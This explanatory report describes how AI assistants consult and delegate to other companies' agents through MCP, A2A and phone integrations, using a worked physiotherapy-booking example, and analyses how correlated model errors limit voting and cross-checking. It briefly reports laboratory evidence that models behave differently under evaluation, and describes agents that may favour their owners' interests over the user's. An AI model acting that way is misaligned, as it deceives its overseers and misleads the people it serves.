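# Networks of AI applications that consult one another: benefits and risks

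## What does it mean for AI applications to consult one another?

An AI application consults another when it asks that application for information or advice and uses the reply in its own answer or action. It does this on behalf of a person, and the other application often belongs to a different company. A hypothetical but ordinary errand shows how this works.

Ruth has had a sore knee for a month. She tells the assistant on her phone to find someone who can look at it. The assistant checks her calendar app and finds that she is free on Tuesday afternoon and Thursday morning. It then asks her health app, which holds her step counts and symptom diary, what sort of clinician she needs and how soon. The health app recommends a physiotherapist within two weeks. The insurer's agent replies that her policy pays for six sessions at any clinic on the insurer's list. The assistant then asks the agent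 of one of these clinics for a slot when Ruth is free, and the clinic's agent books one and sends a confirmation. Afterwards the assistant, the health app and the clinic's agent each write a note in a shared care record, which all three can read next time. Ruth sees only one message, which says that her appointment is on Thursday at 9.40 and that the insurer will pay.

### The terms

A *model* is a trained system, such as a large language model, that produces an application's answers. An *AI application* is a product, such as Ruth's health app or a shop's customer-service bot, that runs on one or more models. The distinction matters because many products can use the same model. For example, Ruth's assistant and her health app could run on the same model even if they came from rival companies.

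An *assistant* is an AI application that works for a particular person and has access to some of that person's data and accounts. An *agent* is an AI application that can take actions, such as sending a message or making a purchase, as well as answer questions. Ruth's assistant becomes an agent when she lets it book things. The clinic's agent is not an assistant, because it works for the clinic. An *adviser* is whichever application is being consulted. The health app is the adviser when the assistant asks it about the knee, but if it passed the question on to a medical reference service, that service would be the adviser to the health app.

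The assistant not only consults the clinic but also delegates to it. *Delegation* means that one agent hands a task to another, which carries it out and reports back. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, that this involves more than dividing up a job, because whoever delegates also assigns authority and responsibility, which raises the question of who is accountable for the result. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) starts from the contract-law definition of delegation, the transfer of contractual duties from one party to another. It treats the human as the delegator and the agent as the delegate, who may pass part of its authority to another agent.

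That last possibility is why the limits on a delegation matter. *Overlaying Governance* sorts delegations partly by their limits, most of which apply easily to Ruth's errand. She could let her assistant book only at clinics on the insurer's list (a condition), only until Friday (a time limit), or only if her husband agrees as well (a group approval). Without a limit on depth, she would not know how long a chain she had authorised, so she could also let the clinic's agent do the booking but not hand it to a third company's scheduling service.

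### Four kinds of link

The calendar is the simplest case. The assistant fetches a list of entries and does all the reasoning itself. The entries may be out of date, but they contain no judgements that could be wrong.

Asking for advice is different, because the reply is a judgement. "A physiotherapist within two weeks" is a model's conclusion from a month of step counts and symptoms. The assistant can't inspect that model, and can't redo the work without the records. Whether a reply is data or advice depends on its content and has little to do with which product sent it. If the calendar app replied that Thursday is better because Ruth tends to cancel on Tuesdays, it too would be giving advice. The insurer's answer, "Your policy pays for six sessions", is harder to classify. It may be a fact from a database, or it may be a model's interpretation of a forty-page policy, which the model could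 have misread. The two can look identical to the assistant.

When the assistant hands over a task, the other agent changes something in the world. Tomašev and colleagues list properties of a task that bear on how carefully one should delegate it. The two that matter most here are verifiability, which is how easy it is to check the outcome, and reversibility, which is whether anyone can undo it. A physiotherapy booking is easy to check and undo, because Ruth can read the confirmation and cancel the slot. If she had asked an agent to settle a disputed bill with the insurer, she would have had trouble judging whether it got her a fair deal, and she might have been unable to reopen the matter.

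A shared store of messages or memory is the least noticeable of the four links. The assistant reads what other applications left there, perhaps months earlier, without asking them anything. Designers already use this arrangement inside single products. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2025), a survey of three decades of agent systems, includes MetaGPT, whose agents have specialised roles and communicate over a message bus, a common channel where each agent posts messages and picks up those that concern it. Ruth's care record works in a similar way, but is shared by applications with different owners. Suppose that in the spring her assistant finds a note there reading "avoid physiotherapy". A physiotherapist may have dictated it after an examination, or an application may have guessed it from a missed session. The note can steer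 the assistant's next booking as firmly as any advice, even though the assistant has, strictly speaking, consulted nobody.

### When the adviser belongs to someone else

Many AI products already contain several agents, one of which divides the work among the others. A single company builds all the agents and can make them serve the same goal. Ruth's errand involves four or five companies, and nobody can do that for all of their agents.

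The parties' interests may differ. The clinic earns money when it fills its diary, while the insurer saves money if Ruth accepts a cheaper treatment, or none. This matters even if no agent is programmed to lie, because the insurer's agent can serve its owner by truthfully mentioning the cheapest option first. Economists call the general form of this the principal-agent problem, in which a person delegates a task to someone whose motives differ from their own. Tomašev and colleagues think that most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda that conflicts with their users' instructions, although they note laboratory evidence that models can behave differently under evaluation. They expect the situation to change once agents act for different people and organisations with objectives unknown to one another, as in Ruth's errand.

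Having every agent faithfully do what its own user or owner wants is not enough to prevent conflict if the interests of those users and owners diverge, as Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. For example, if two assistants try to book the last appointment on Thursday for two people with sore knees, one person will be disappointed even if both assistants serve their users perfectly.

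The applications also differ in knowledge. The clinic's agent has information about which physiotherapist has experience with knees and how often Thursday patients cancel. The health app may run on a model with extra medical training or on an ordinary one with a medical-looking interface, and Ruth's assistant may have no way of telling which. The insurer holds her claims history, the health app her symptoms and the assistant her messages, but none of them holds everything. The assistant consults other applications because they have knowledge and data it lacks, which also makes their replies hard to check. A careful assistant therefore has to assess separately what the adviser knows and what the adviser's owner stands to gain.

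People saw the commercial side of this early. In an undated conversation on the website Edge, an interviewer told Pattie Maes, who designed software agents at the MIT Media Lab, that her work there was pure research, but that companies with things to sell would build the agents most people got. He argued that people's agents would belong to the search company or the bookseller unless they configured an agent themselves or paid for one that they strictly controlled.

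### Two early versions

Around 1994, AI assistants learned by watching their users, so a new one was useless for some time, and even an old one knew only the situations its user had already met. *Collaborative Interface Agents* (Lashkari, Metral and Maes, 1994) describes a system in which an assistant that lacked experience could ask other users' assistants what those users would do.

Each agent learned which peers to trust. For each class of situation, such as messages from a mailing list, it kept a trust value between 0 and 1 for every peer. A peer replied to a request with a prediction and a degree of confidence, and the agent compared the prediction with what its own user then did. Trust in the peer rose if the prediction matched and fell if it didn't, with a larger drop when the peer had been confident. An agent could also test peers it had never tried by asking about old situations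 for which it already knew the right action. The peers could not distinguish these tests from real requests.

To combine several replies, the agent multiplied each peer's confidence by its trust in that peer, added up the products for each suggested action, and took the action with the highest total. Suppose a peer with trust 0.9 suggests deleting a message, with confidence 0.5, while two peers with trust 0.3 each suggest filing it, with confidence 0.8. Deleting scores 0.45 and filing scores 0.48, so the agent files the message. The agent also adopted the confidence of the most confident peer behind the winning action (0.8 in this example), however little it trusted that peer. Lashkari and colleagues were already exploring better rules.

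*Collaborative Interface Agents* reports a three-day trial using the real e-mail of two graduate students, about 100 messages each. On its own, the new agent needed roughly 40 examples before it could consistently offer suggestions. With advice from the other student's experienced agent, it made accurate predictions with high confidence from the start. This is weak evidence for any general claim, because the trial had only one adviser and one learner, and both students belonged to the same research group and filed the same music mailing list in the same way. The method also relied on quick feedback, which Ruth's assistant lacks. An e-mail agent can see within hours what its user did with a message and check whether its advisers were right, whereas nobody may ever find out whether a physiotherapist was the right choice for the knee.

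The second precursor resembles an early version of Ruth's errand. *The Semantic Web* (Berners-Lee, Hendler and Lassila, 2001) opens with a brother and sister, Pete and Lucy, whose mother needs a course of physical therapy. Lucy's agent gets details of the prescribed treatment from the doctor's agent and searches for well-rated providers within 20 miles that her mother's insurance covers. It then matches the free appointments supplied by the providers' agents against the family's schedules. Pete dislikes the result and has his agent search again with stricter preferences. Lucy's agent trusts his completely for this task, and gives it the data it has already sorted and the certificates needed for access.

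In that design, programs would get their understanding from the data. People who published web pages would label the contents in machine-readable form and link the labels to ontologies, documents that formally define terms and the relations between them. Berners-Lee and colleagues give the example of a man who hires clowns to deliver balloons to his customers. The clown company copies the addresses from his database without knowing that they are billing addresses, many of them post office boxes, and the clowns end up entertaining postal workers. A program needs a way to find out when two databases mean different things by "address".

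The labelled web did not reach the scale its designers hoped for. By 2006, as Petrova and colleagues recount, Berners-Lee and his co-authors conceded that the idea "remains largely unrealised". Petrova and colleagues' survey gives two explanations, each described in different places as the main one. Labelling was expensive and no business model paid for it, and the agents could not reason well enough to justify the effort. I read these as compatible, since few people will pay to label pages for agents that can do little with the labels. In a parallel effort, a standards body founded in 1996 defined a formal language for messages between agents, but it did not spread on the open web either. Experiments showed that even agents that followed the standard needed further private agreements before they could work together.

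### Why language models brought the idea back

Those private agreements were the obstacle. *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) describes what two programs need before they can exchange even a weather report. They need shared definitions, including what "rainy" means and how temperature is measured. They also need a shared format, so that the receiver can identify which field holds the temperature and read the number as Celsius. Programmers can settle all this once for a narrow domain such as banking data, but to cover everything a person might want to ask, somebody would have to settle it again for every topic.

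A language model removes most of that preparation. It has a working knowledge of many subjects from its training text, and it can interpret a request that nobody anticipated. Ruth's assistant can ask the clinic's agent whether there is a step at the entrance and whether her sister may sit in, even if no programmer on either side has defined a data field for either question. Petrova and colleagues describe this change as moving meaning from the data into the model.

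Berners-Lee and colleagues wanted an agent that received a surprising answer to be able to demand a proof, written in a common logical language, that its own software could check. A language model can give reasons in fluent prose, but software can't check prose in that way. Ordinary language is also ambiguous, and Marro and colleagues add that running a model costs far more than calling a conventional program for the same job. They propose that agents with no previous contact start in ordinary language, then agree on a fixed format for exchanges that keep recurring and handle those with cheap, conventional code. A clinic that takes hundreds of bookings a day would probably put the bookings in a fixed format and leave the question about the step to the model.

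Agents that belong to different parties were not yet common when these arguments appeared. In 2025, Hammond and colleagues still described groups of advanced agents as relatively rare. By early 2026, more than 50 organisations had published descriptions of their agents for other organisations' agents to read, according to Petrova and colleagues. The organisations used one of the new *protocols*, which are shared rules for messages that let software from different makers connect.

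For someone like Ruth, consultation between applications could affect the quality of the answers she gets and how much she can do alone that used to require a knowledgeable friend or a paid helper. The links may also cause failures that none of the applications would have had by itself. If most assistants consult the same few models, the companies that run those models will influence many decisions, most of them small, such as which clinic to visit about a knee.

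## How do AI applications on devices and services connect?

To arrange Ruth's appointment, her assistant has to read the calendar on her phone, get an answer from her insurer's computers and deal with a clinic whose software it has never used. Each job uses a different kind of connection. Phone makers provide ways for assistants to use the apps on the device. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an AI application to tools and data on other machines, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent give a task to another without seeing how the other works internally.

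### Inside the phone

Developers design apps for people who look at a screen and tap it. An assistant needs another way to find out what an app can do, so Google and Apple ask developers to describe the app's functions in a form that software can read.

Google calls these declared actions AppFunctions. Android Developers' *Overview of AppFunctions* describes how they work, and Ruth's assistant could use one to put her appointment in the calendar. The calendar's developer would already have written a function that creates an event from a title and a starting time, and described it in a line of plain English. A software library lists all the app's functions in a file, which Android uses to index them on the phone. The assistant would look up the available functions, and its model would read their descriptions, pick the one that creates events and fill in the inputs, turning "Thursday at 9.40"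 into a date and a time. The calendar app would then run the function and return the new event, or an error explaining what went wrong.

Apps can work together this way without being designed to. In another of Google's examples, a user asks for the noodle recipe in Lisa's email and wants the ingredients on a shopping list. The assistant calls the email app's search function, picks out the ingredients, and calls a function in the shopping-list app. All data passed between the two apps goes through the assistant. Android lets only authorised system assistants call functions in other apps.

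Apple's equivalent, App Intents, handles an app's content and its actions separately. According to Apple's developer page *What's new in iOS 27*, an app can add its content to the index behind Spotlight, the phone's search feature, so that Siri can find an item and credit the app it came from. The app declares its actions in a separate scheme, and people can ask for them in their own words. Developers can also label what is on the screen, so that Ruth could look at an appointment and say "move this to Friday".

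Apple (2026) says that the index stays on the device, while Siri's models run partly on the device and partly on Apple's servers. Siri can search another company's app only if the developer has connected it to Spotlight, so it might not be able to search Ruth's symptom diary. AppleInsider's *iOS 27 is available to download to your iPhone right now* (2026) reported that the new Siri was released to the public with iOS 27 on 14 September 2026. Apple had announced in June that it would not initially offer the new Siri on iPhones in the European Union, or on any device in China.

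If an app has declared no functions for an assistant to call, the assistant can still operate it as a person would, by reading the screen, tapping and typing. *The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, 2026) presents this as Android's fallback for apps without a dedicated integration. The first preview, in February 2026, ran on Samsung's Galaxy S26 phones and some Pixel 10s, and covered selected apps for food delivery, groceries and taxi rides in the United States and Korea. The user can watch the assistant work and take over at any point, and Google designed it to alert the user before a purchase. This is convenient for developers, who don't have to do anything, but it also means they haven't chosen what the assistant may do in their apps. The method is probably also more fragile than calling a function, which returns either a result or an error. After tapping "Confirm", for example, the assistant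 has to judge from the next screen whether the booking went through.

Most of these links fetch data or carry out simple actions. Siri's link to ChatGPT is closer to consultation, because a second company's model writes the answer. Siri has had this link since iOS 18.2 (MacRumors, *iOS 27 Rumored to Feature All-New Siri App With 'Extensions' Feature*, 2026). When Siri can't handle a question, it suggests sending it to ChatGPT, and users can also ask for ChatGPT directly (MacRumors, *Apple Plans to Let Rival AI Chatbots Integrate With Siri*, 2026). In the June test version of iOS 27, users of the new Siri app could press and hold the text field to choose which of the two would answer (Mendes, *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*, 2026). A user who makes that choice knows which company's AI is answering, unlike Ruth, who received one message at the end of her errand.

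### Tools and data on other machines

According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the protocol, MCP began as a way for a single AI application, such as Anthropic's Claude Desktop, to connect to a program on the same computer. Developers have since extended it to programs across the internet. The AI application is the *host*. It runs a *client*, which handles the connection to a *server*, the program that offers the tools and data.

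Suppose Ruth's insurer runs an MCP server. The assistant's client first asks for a list of tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs. One might be "check_coverage", with the description "Returns the number of treatment sessions that a policy pays for". The assistant gives these descriptions to its model along with Ruth's request. If the model decides that it needs the tool, the client sends a call, which in simplified form looks like this:

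```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "check_coverage",
    "arguments": {
      "policy": "RJ-2217",
      "treatment": "physiotherapy"
    }
  }
}
```

The server does the work, perhaps by querying a database, and returns a structured result such as "6 sessions, listed clinics only". The model then uses that result in its answer. This is the last step of the sequence in *01 core concepts*, a lesson for developers.

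The model relies mainly on a tool's description when choosing it, and can't see whether a database or a second model lies behind the tool. Jones and Blount (2026), in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, write that the boundary between the two protocols depends on the kind of interaction, not the code behind the endpoint. MCP can therefore carry advice as easily as data.

The current version of MCP dates from 28 July 2026. Client and server used to exchange opening messages and then keep a session open. Now every request carries the information needed to answer it, so any of the insurer's machines can handle any request. If a tool needs something from the user halfway through, the server now returns a request for input, and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached. In the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement, the database company Supabase says that this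 will let its tools check with the user before they create a project that costs money or run a query that deletes data.

The host controls what happens to the result after it arrives. According to its documentation, the Model Context Protocol does not dictate how applications use their models or manage the material they receive. Ruth's assistant could repeat the insurer's answer word for word, or shorten it to "you're covered" and omit the condition about listed clinics.

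### From one agent to another

A tool call suits a question with known inputs and a quick answer, but the clinic's agent may need to ask a question back, offer a different day, or wait for a receptionist to approve the booking. Google released A2A in April 2025 for exchanges like this. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that the protocol treats the other agent as opaque. Ruth's assistant can't see the clinic agent's tools, memory, model or plan. It sees the agent's card, a task number and the task's stages.

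The card is a file that the clinic publishes at a standard location on its website. A simplified one might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "Riverside Clinic booking agent",
  "description": "Books and changes physiotherapy appointments",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    {
      "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON",
      "protocolVersion": "1.0",
      "url": "(address for tasks)"
    }
  ],
  "skills": [
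    {
      "id": "book-physio",
      "name": "Book physiotherapy",
      "description": "Finds a free slot and reserves it",
      "examples": ["Knee assessment on Thursday morning"]
    }
  ]
}
```

The assistant reads the skills to judge whether this agent can do the job. It then goes down the list of interfaces, which a real card may give in several technical formats, and uses the first one it supports. A real card also states how the assistant must authenticate itself. The clinic writes all of this about itself. Ghumare observes that the examples are closer to product copy than documentation, because other agents read the skills when deciding where to send work.

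The assistant first has to find the card. Jones and Blount note that A2A prescribes no global directory of agents. An assistant can use a public catalogue or a company's private one, or its developer can give it the card's location. If it knows the clinic's website, it can look in the standard place on the site.

The assistant then sends a message:

```json
{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "m-1",
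    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [
      {
        "text": "First appointment for a sore knee. Free Tuesday afternoon or Thursday morning."
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

The clinic's agent can answer a simple question, such as whether the building has a lift, with a single message. A booking takes longer, so the agent creates a task with its own number and marks it as submitted and then as working. If the agent needs information about whether Ruth has had surgery on the knee, it changes the state to "input required" and waits. The assistant finds the answer, or asks Ruth, and sends a second message with the same task number. When the booking is done, the agent marks the task as completed and attaches the result, a confirmation for Thursday at 9.40, which A2A calls an *artifact*. A task can also end as failed, cancelled or rejected. Once it has ended, it accepts no more messages, so a change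 of plan requires a new task.

By default, the assistant's first call stays open until the task ends or the clinic's agent needs something from it. That works for a booking that takes five seconds, but not for one that waits overnight for a receptionist. For longer tasks, the assistant can check back at intervals, receive updates over an open connection, or give the clinic's agent an address to send them to.

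A single errand can use both protocols. In an example from Jones and Blount, a restaurant's agent uses MCP to read its stock records and A2A to order an ingredient from a supplier's agent, which may suggest a substitute if the ingredient has run out. Ruth's clinic could similarly use an agent that takes her request over A2A and reads the clinic's diary through MCP, though her assistant would see only the A2A exchange.

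### An assistant outside the phone makers' systems

Apple and Google decide how assistants reach the apps on their phones. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, avoids much of this control by running on the user's own computer and exchanging messages with them through services they already use, such as WhatsApp, Signal or Telegram. Ruth could leave it running on a laptop at home and text it from the bus.

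Her text would arrive at the Gateway, a program that runs continuously on the laptop. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps that follow. The software converts messages from different services into a common format and routes each to the right conversation. Another component, the agent runtime, breaks the job into steps and consults a model, which Ruth can choose from several companies. It may also load a *skill*, a package of instructions and scripts for a particular kind of job, which other users may have written. To act, it can open files, run commands or control a web browser, so it could fill in the clinic's booking form even if the clinic had no agent. It can store Ruth's preferences for next time, and its reply appears in the same chat.

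OpenClaw's documentation says "No hosted service in the middle", which is true of the Gateway. But the text of Ruth's request still goes to the company that provides the model, unless she also runs a model on her own hardware.

The design lets an assistant do much more than the phone routes do. An Android assistant that uses AppFunctions can do only what the developers have declared. OpenClaw can potentially do whatever Ruth's account on the laptop can do, subject to the limits she sets. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) describes OpenClaw as one of a class of agents that read untrusted web pages and documents and often act with access to the user's files and passwords. The paper lists 30 similar projects, including a single-file assistant for Telegram and versions that run on very small chips.

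OpenClaw first appeared in November 2025. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, announced in *OpenClaw, OpenAI and the future* that he was joining OpenAI and that the project would move to a foundation. OpenClaw's documentation now describes that foundation as an independent non-profit and says that no AI laboratory owns the project, although Steinberger wrote that OpenAI sponsored it. Version 2.0, which InfoQ covered in September in *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026), included changes to the assistant's installation, memory, skills and security.

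### What the adoption figures count

A2A gained official support quickly. Google gave it to the Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, in June 2025, and IBM's competing protocol merged into it that August. Version 1.0, the first stable specification, followed in March 2026. In April, the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* (2026) reported that supporting organisations had grown from more than 50 to more than 150 in a year, and that Google, Microsoft and Amazon had built the protocol into their cloud platforms. On 17 August the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, where it joined MCP.

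Support for a standard doesn't measure how often agents with different owners consult one another. A company can endorse A2A and never use it, or use it only among its own agents, as when a bank's fraud agent sends tasks to its payments agent. The Linux Foundation reports production use of A2A in supply chains, finance, insurance and IT, but it does not say how many exchanges are between different companies.

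MCP's figures have a similar problem. The project counts close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits, while Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published on the same day, gives more than 400 million, four times as many as at the start of the year. Automated systems can download the same kit many times without any person making a request. Honeycomb, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, gives a figure that is closer to a measure of use. It says in MCP's announcement that agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries it receives each month. But that figure comes from one company, and the agents are fetching data rather than asking for advice.

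The better evidence that A2A links agents across companies comes from phones in China. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that Huawei has made A2A the standard link between Celia, the assistant in its operating system, and agents inside apps. Celia fully consults these agents, since it can hand them long tasks or ask them for recommendations. Tencent's WeChat is among the first big apps to connect with assistants from Huawei and other phone makers, so that people can start messages and calls through them. The foundation doesn't report how often people use these connections. I therefore think agents from different companies can consult one another on real phones, but nobody has shown how often they do.

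### What a successful exchange leaves open

Suppose every step of Ruth's booking works and her assistant receives a task marked "completed". The clinic's agent set that state itself, and the message would look the same if the agent had misread the diary and given her another patient's slot. The insurer's "6 sessions" would arrive in the correct format whether or not the policy covers six. Even a signed card shows only that nobody has altered it since the clinic signed it, and a clinic can sign an exaggerated description of its own skills.

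Neither protocol ensures that an adviser puts Ruth's interests first. The clinic's agent could follow every rule of A2A and still favor the clinic's income. A2A keeps the agent's plan private, so Ruth's assistant would see a valid offer but not how the agent arrived at it.

The clinic has the opposite problem, since it can't tell from the message what Ruth wants. The message was labelled "ROLE_USER", but her assistant's model wrote it, and the label would be the same if the model had misunderstood her. A valid login shows that the software has access to her account, but not that she agreed to this use of it. For purchases, an additional standard called the Agent Payments Protocol can carry verifiable proof that someone authorised the payment. An ordinary booking comes with no such proof, so the clinic has only the assistant's message as evidence that Ruth wants to come on Thursday at 9.40.

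## When does asking another AI give a better answer?

Asking other applications about Ruth's knee can help her assistant in two ways. They may have information it lacks, such as what her policy covers. And even when every application has the same facts, if another model makes different mistakes, comparing the answers may expose an error the assistant would have missed.

Asking another AI can help a great deal when it knows something the assistant doesn't. The assistant can't work out by reasoning how many sessions Ruth's policy pays for, so one accurate reply from the insurer replaces a guess with the right answer. The gain from models making different mistakes is harder to get. Researchers have mostly measured this second gain, since they usually put the same test question to several models. Their results are therefore of little use in deciding whether to ask the insurer. They matter for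 a question such as whether the knee needs a doctor, where Ruth could describe the same symptoms to three applications and get three opinions.

### What three opinions are worth

Suppose someone asks three applications the same question and takes the majority answer. Each application is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by another. All three are right 51.2% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2). The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time, and the error rate falls from 20% to 10.4%.

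This is a small case of the jury theorem that Condorcet published in 1785. If voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the probability that the majority is right approaches 100% as the group grows. Adding voters makes the majority less accurate if each is right less than half the time. For example, the majority of three independent advisers who are each right 40% of the time is right only 35.2% of the time.

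Now suppose that half the time all three applications share one answer, perhaps because they pass the question to the same model. In those cases the majority is no more accurate than a single application, at 80%. In the other cases it is still right 89.6% of the time. The average is 84.8%, which is half the improvement that consulting the other applications gave before.

Sharing does even more to weaken what Ruth can infer when the applications agree. If the three applications answer a yes-or-no question independently, they all agree on the right answer 51.2% of the time and on the wrong one only 0.8% of the time, so a unanimous panel is right in 98.5% of cases. If they share an answer half the time, they agree on the right answer 65.6% of the time and on the wrong one 10.4% of the time. A unanimous panel is then right in only 86.3% of cases, though Ruth sees the same agreement either way.

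A split among advisers is no reason to throw the majority's answer away, although the margin matters. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, consider 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time. The majority is almost certain to be right, but at least two advisers dissent in about 61% of cases. With 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8 to 6. In Ruth's panel of three independent advisers, a 2 to 1 vote is right 80% of the time, the same as a single adviser.

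When a question has a numerical answer, such as how many weeks an injured knee will take to heal, the natural method is to average the advisers' estimates. If each of n estimates has the same variance v, and every pair has correlation r, the variance of their average is v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m independent estimates would have variance v/m, so averaging n correlated estimates is as precise as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. At r = 0.5, ten advisers are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones. As n grows, this number approaches 1/r, so at r = 0.5 even a thousand advisers are equivalent to fewer than two.

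The formula covers only the scatter of the estimates. If every adviser expects the knee to heal two weeks sooner than it will, the average will also be two weeks too early. Researchers also apply the formula to votes, a use that *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) credits to work from 1989 and 1992. There it describes how much the vote count varies, but doesn't by itself give the accuracy of the majority.

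### How often real models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would have produced 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% by chance.

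Models from the same company tended to share more mistakes, but so did accurate models from different companies. In the most extreme case, a Google model and a model from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time when both were wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two. Someone who consulted both for safety would have received nearly the same opinion twice.

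Raw agreement can overstate how similar good models are, because two models that are each right on 90% of questions will both be right on at least 80%, even if their errors never overlap. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) correct for this by subtracting the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy from the observed agreement, then dividing by the largest excess possible. A score of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent ones would, and higher scores mean more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy, compared each model with those from other developers in its band, and found that similarity rose with accuracy. A user who picks the two best models available is therefore likely to pick a pair with similar blind spots.

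This also weakens the idea of having one AI check another's work. Goel and colleagues had a large Qwen model mark other models' free-text answers without an answer key. It marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which had a key, the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%.

Those models are old, but measurements from 2026 support the same conclusion. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tests models as judges that pick the better of two replies. Errors by leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, close to the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. By the formula above, three judges with a correlation of 0.42 are worth about 1.6 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones. All nine were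 wrong on 51 items (5.1%), compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compares 15 small models on Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of figures that nobody is likely to know exactly. The models' average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 after limiting the influence of extreme cases. One model's repeated attempts varied almost independently around its average, but that average was often wrong in the same direction as the other models' averages, so neither more attempts nor more models could correct it.

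The highest correlation for forecasts comes from Spiro (2026), who reports in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events. This figure overstates how much the models share misconceptions, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and both models in a pair face the same outcome. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular misconception.

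A more direct test is whether a majority vote is more accurate than the individual models. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), three models decided how bets on real events had turned out, and each was right about 82% of the time. If their errors had been independent, their majority would have been right about 91% of the time, but it was right only 82.93% of the time. The models typically failed together because the evidence they retrieved was ambiguous, incomplete or misleading. So using different models may not prevent shared errors. If Ruth's assistant and her health app both read the mistaken note "avoid physiotherapy" in her care record, they could both be wrong even if rival companies trained their models.

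Correlations between pairs of advisers also don't show how often a larger group will all be wrong at once. Suppose that each of three advisers is wrong on half of all questions, and that any two are both wrong on a quarter. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong on an eighth of the questions. But the same figures also fit a group that is never all wrong at once, and one that is all wrong on a quarter of the questions. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, argues that users should measure this joint failure rate directly, because it caps the accuracy of any method that selects one of the advisers' answers, since such a method fails whenever all of them are wrong.

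Chen tested 67 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on competition mathematics. For 5.2% of the problems, no model gave a correct answer. On a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, each question was answered correctly by at least one of 52 models. But when Chen removed the options from 79 of the science questions and asked the models to write their own answers, all of them failed on ten. The counts are small, and this is a preprint by one author at a company. The result is still a reason for caution, because most of the agreement rates above come from multiple-choice tests, while people normally ask an assistant a question without listing the possible answers.

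### Voting, combining drafts and asking a stronger model

The simplest way to combine several answers is to vote, which works best when the wrong answers differ from one another. If two of five models correctly answer 42 and the others answer 17, 39 and 51, then 42 wins even though most of the models are wrong. Asking the same model several times and taking a vote also filters out random slips, such as a dropped digit, but it can't remove a consistent misunderstanding. According to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, as votes are added, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. On the remaining questions, extra votes make the wrong answer look more certain.

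Voting can also be less accurate than asking the best adviser alone. If one adviser is right 95% of the time, two others are each right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 88.9% of the time. Across all 455 possible trios from 15 models, Chen found that the majority was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the best of the three on hard questions and 2 points less accurate on easier ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions.

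These comparisons are a little unfair to voting, because the researchers could identify the best model after marking the answers. Someone who picked one of the three advisers in the example at random would be right only 78.3% of the time, and a vote would be a clear improvement. Voting makes sense only when people can't tell which adviser is best.

When the models are about equally good, variety helps a little. Chen found that, with three answers per vote, a mix of models with similar accuracy beat repeated attempts by the best one by 2.7 percentage points on average. *SLMJury* (2026) finds almost no benefit from voting among small models that judge whether an answer is correct. The best three-judge panel reached 89.61%, against 89.55% for the best single judge, at three times the cost.

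In another method, several models each draft an answer, and another model reads all the drafts and writes a new answer. An early version, mixture-of-agents, repeats this in layers, using the combined answers from one layer as drafts for the next. One draft may be right about the knee and another about the insurance, so the result can be better than any single draft, and the cap on selecting an answer doesn't apply. But the model that combines the drafts has to recognise the good parts, and weak drafts can mislead it. Chen summarises later work in which combining several drafts from the single best model often gave better results than mixing models, unless the mixed models were of similar quality.

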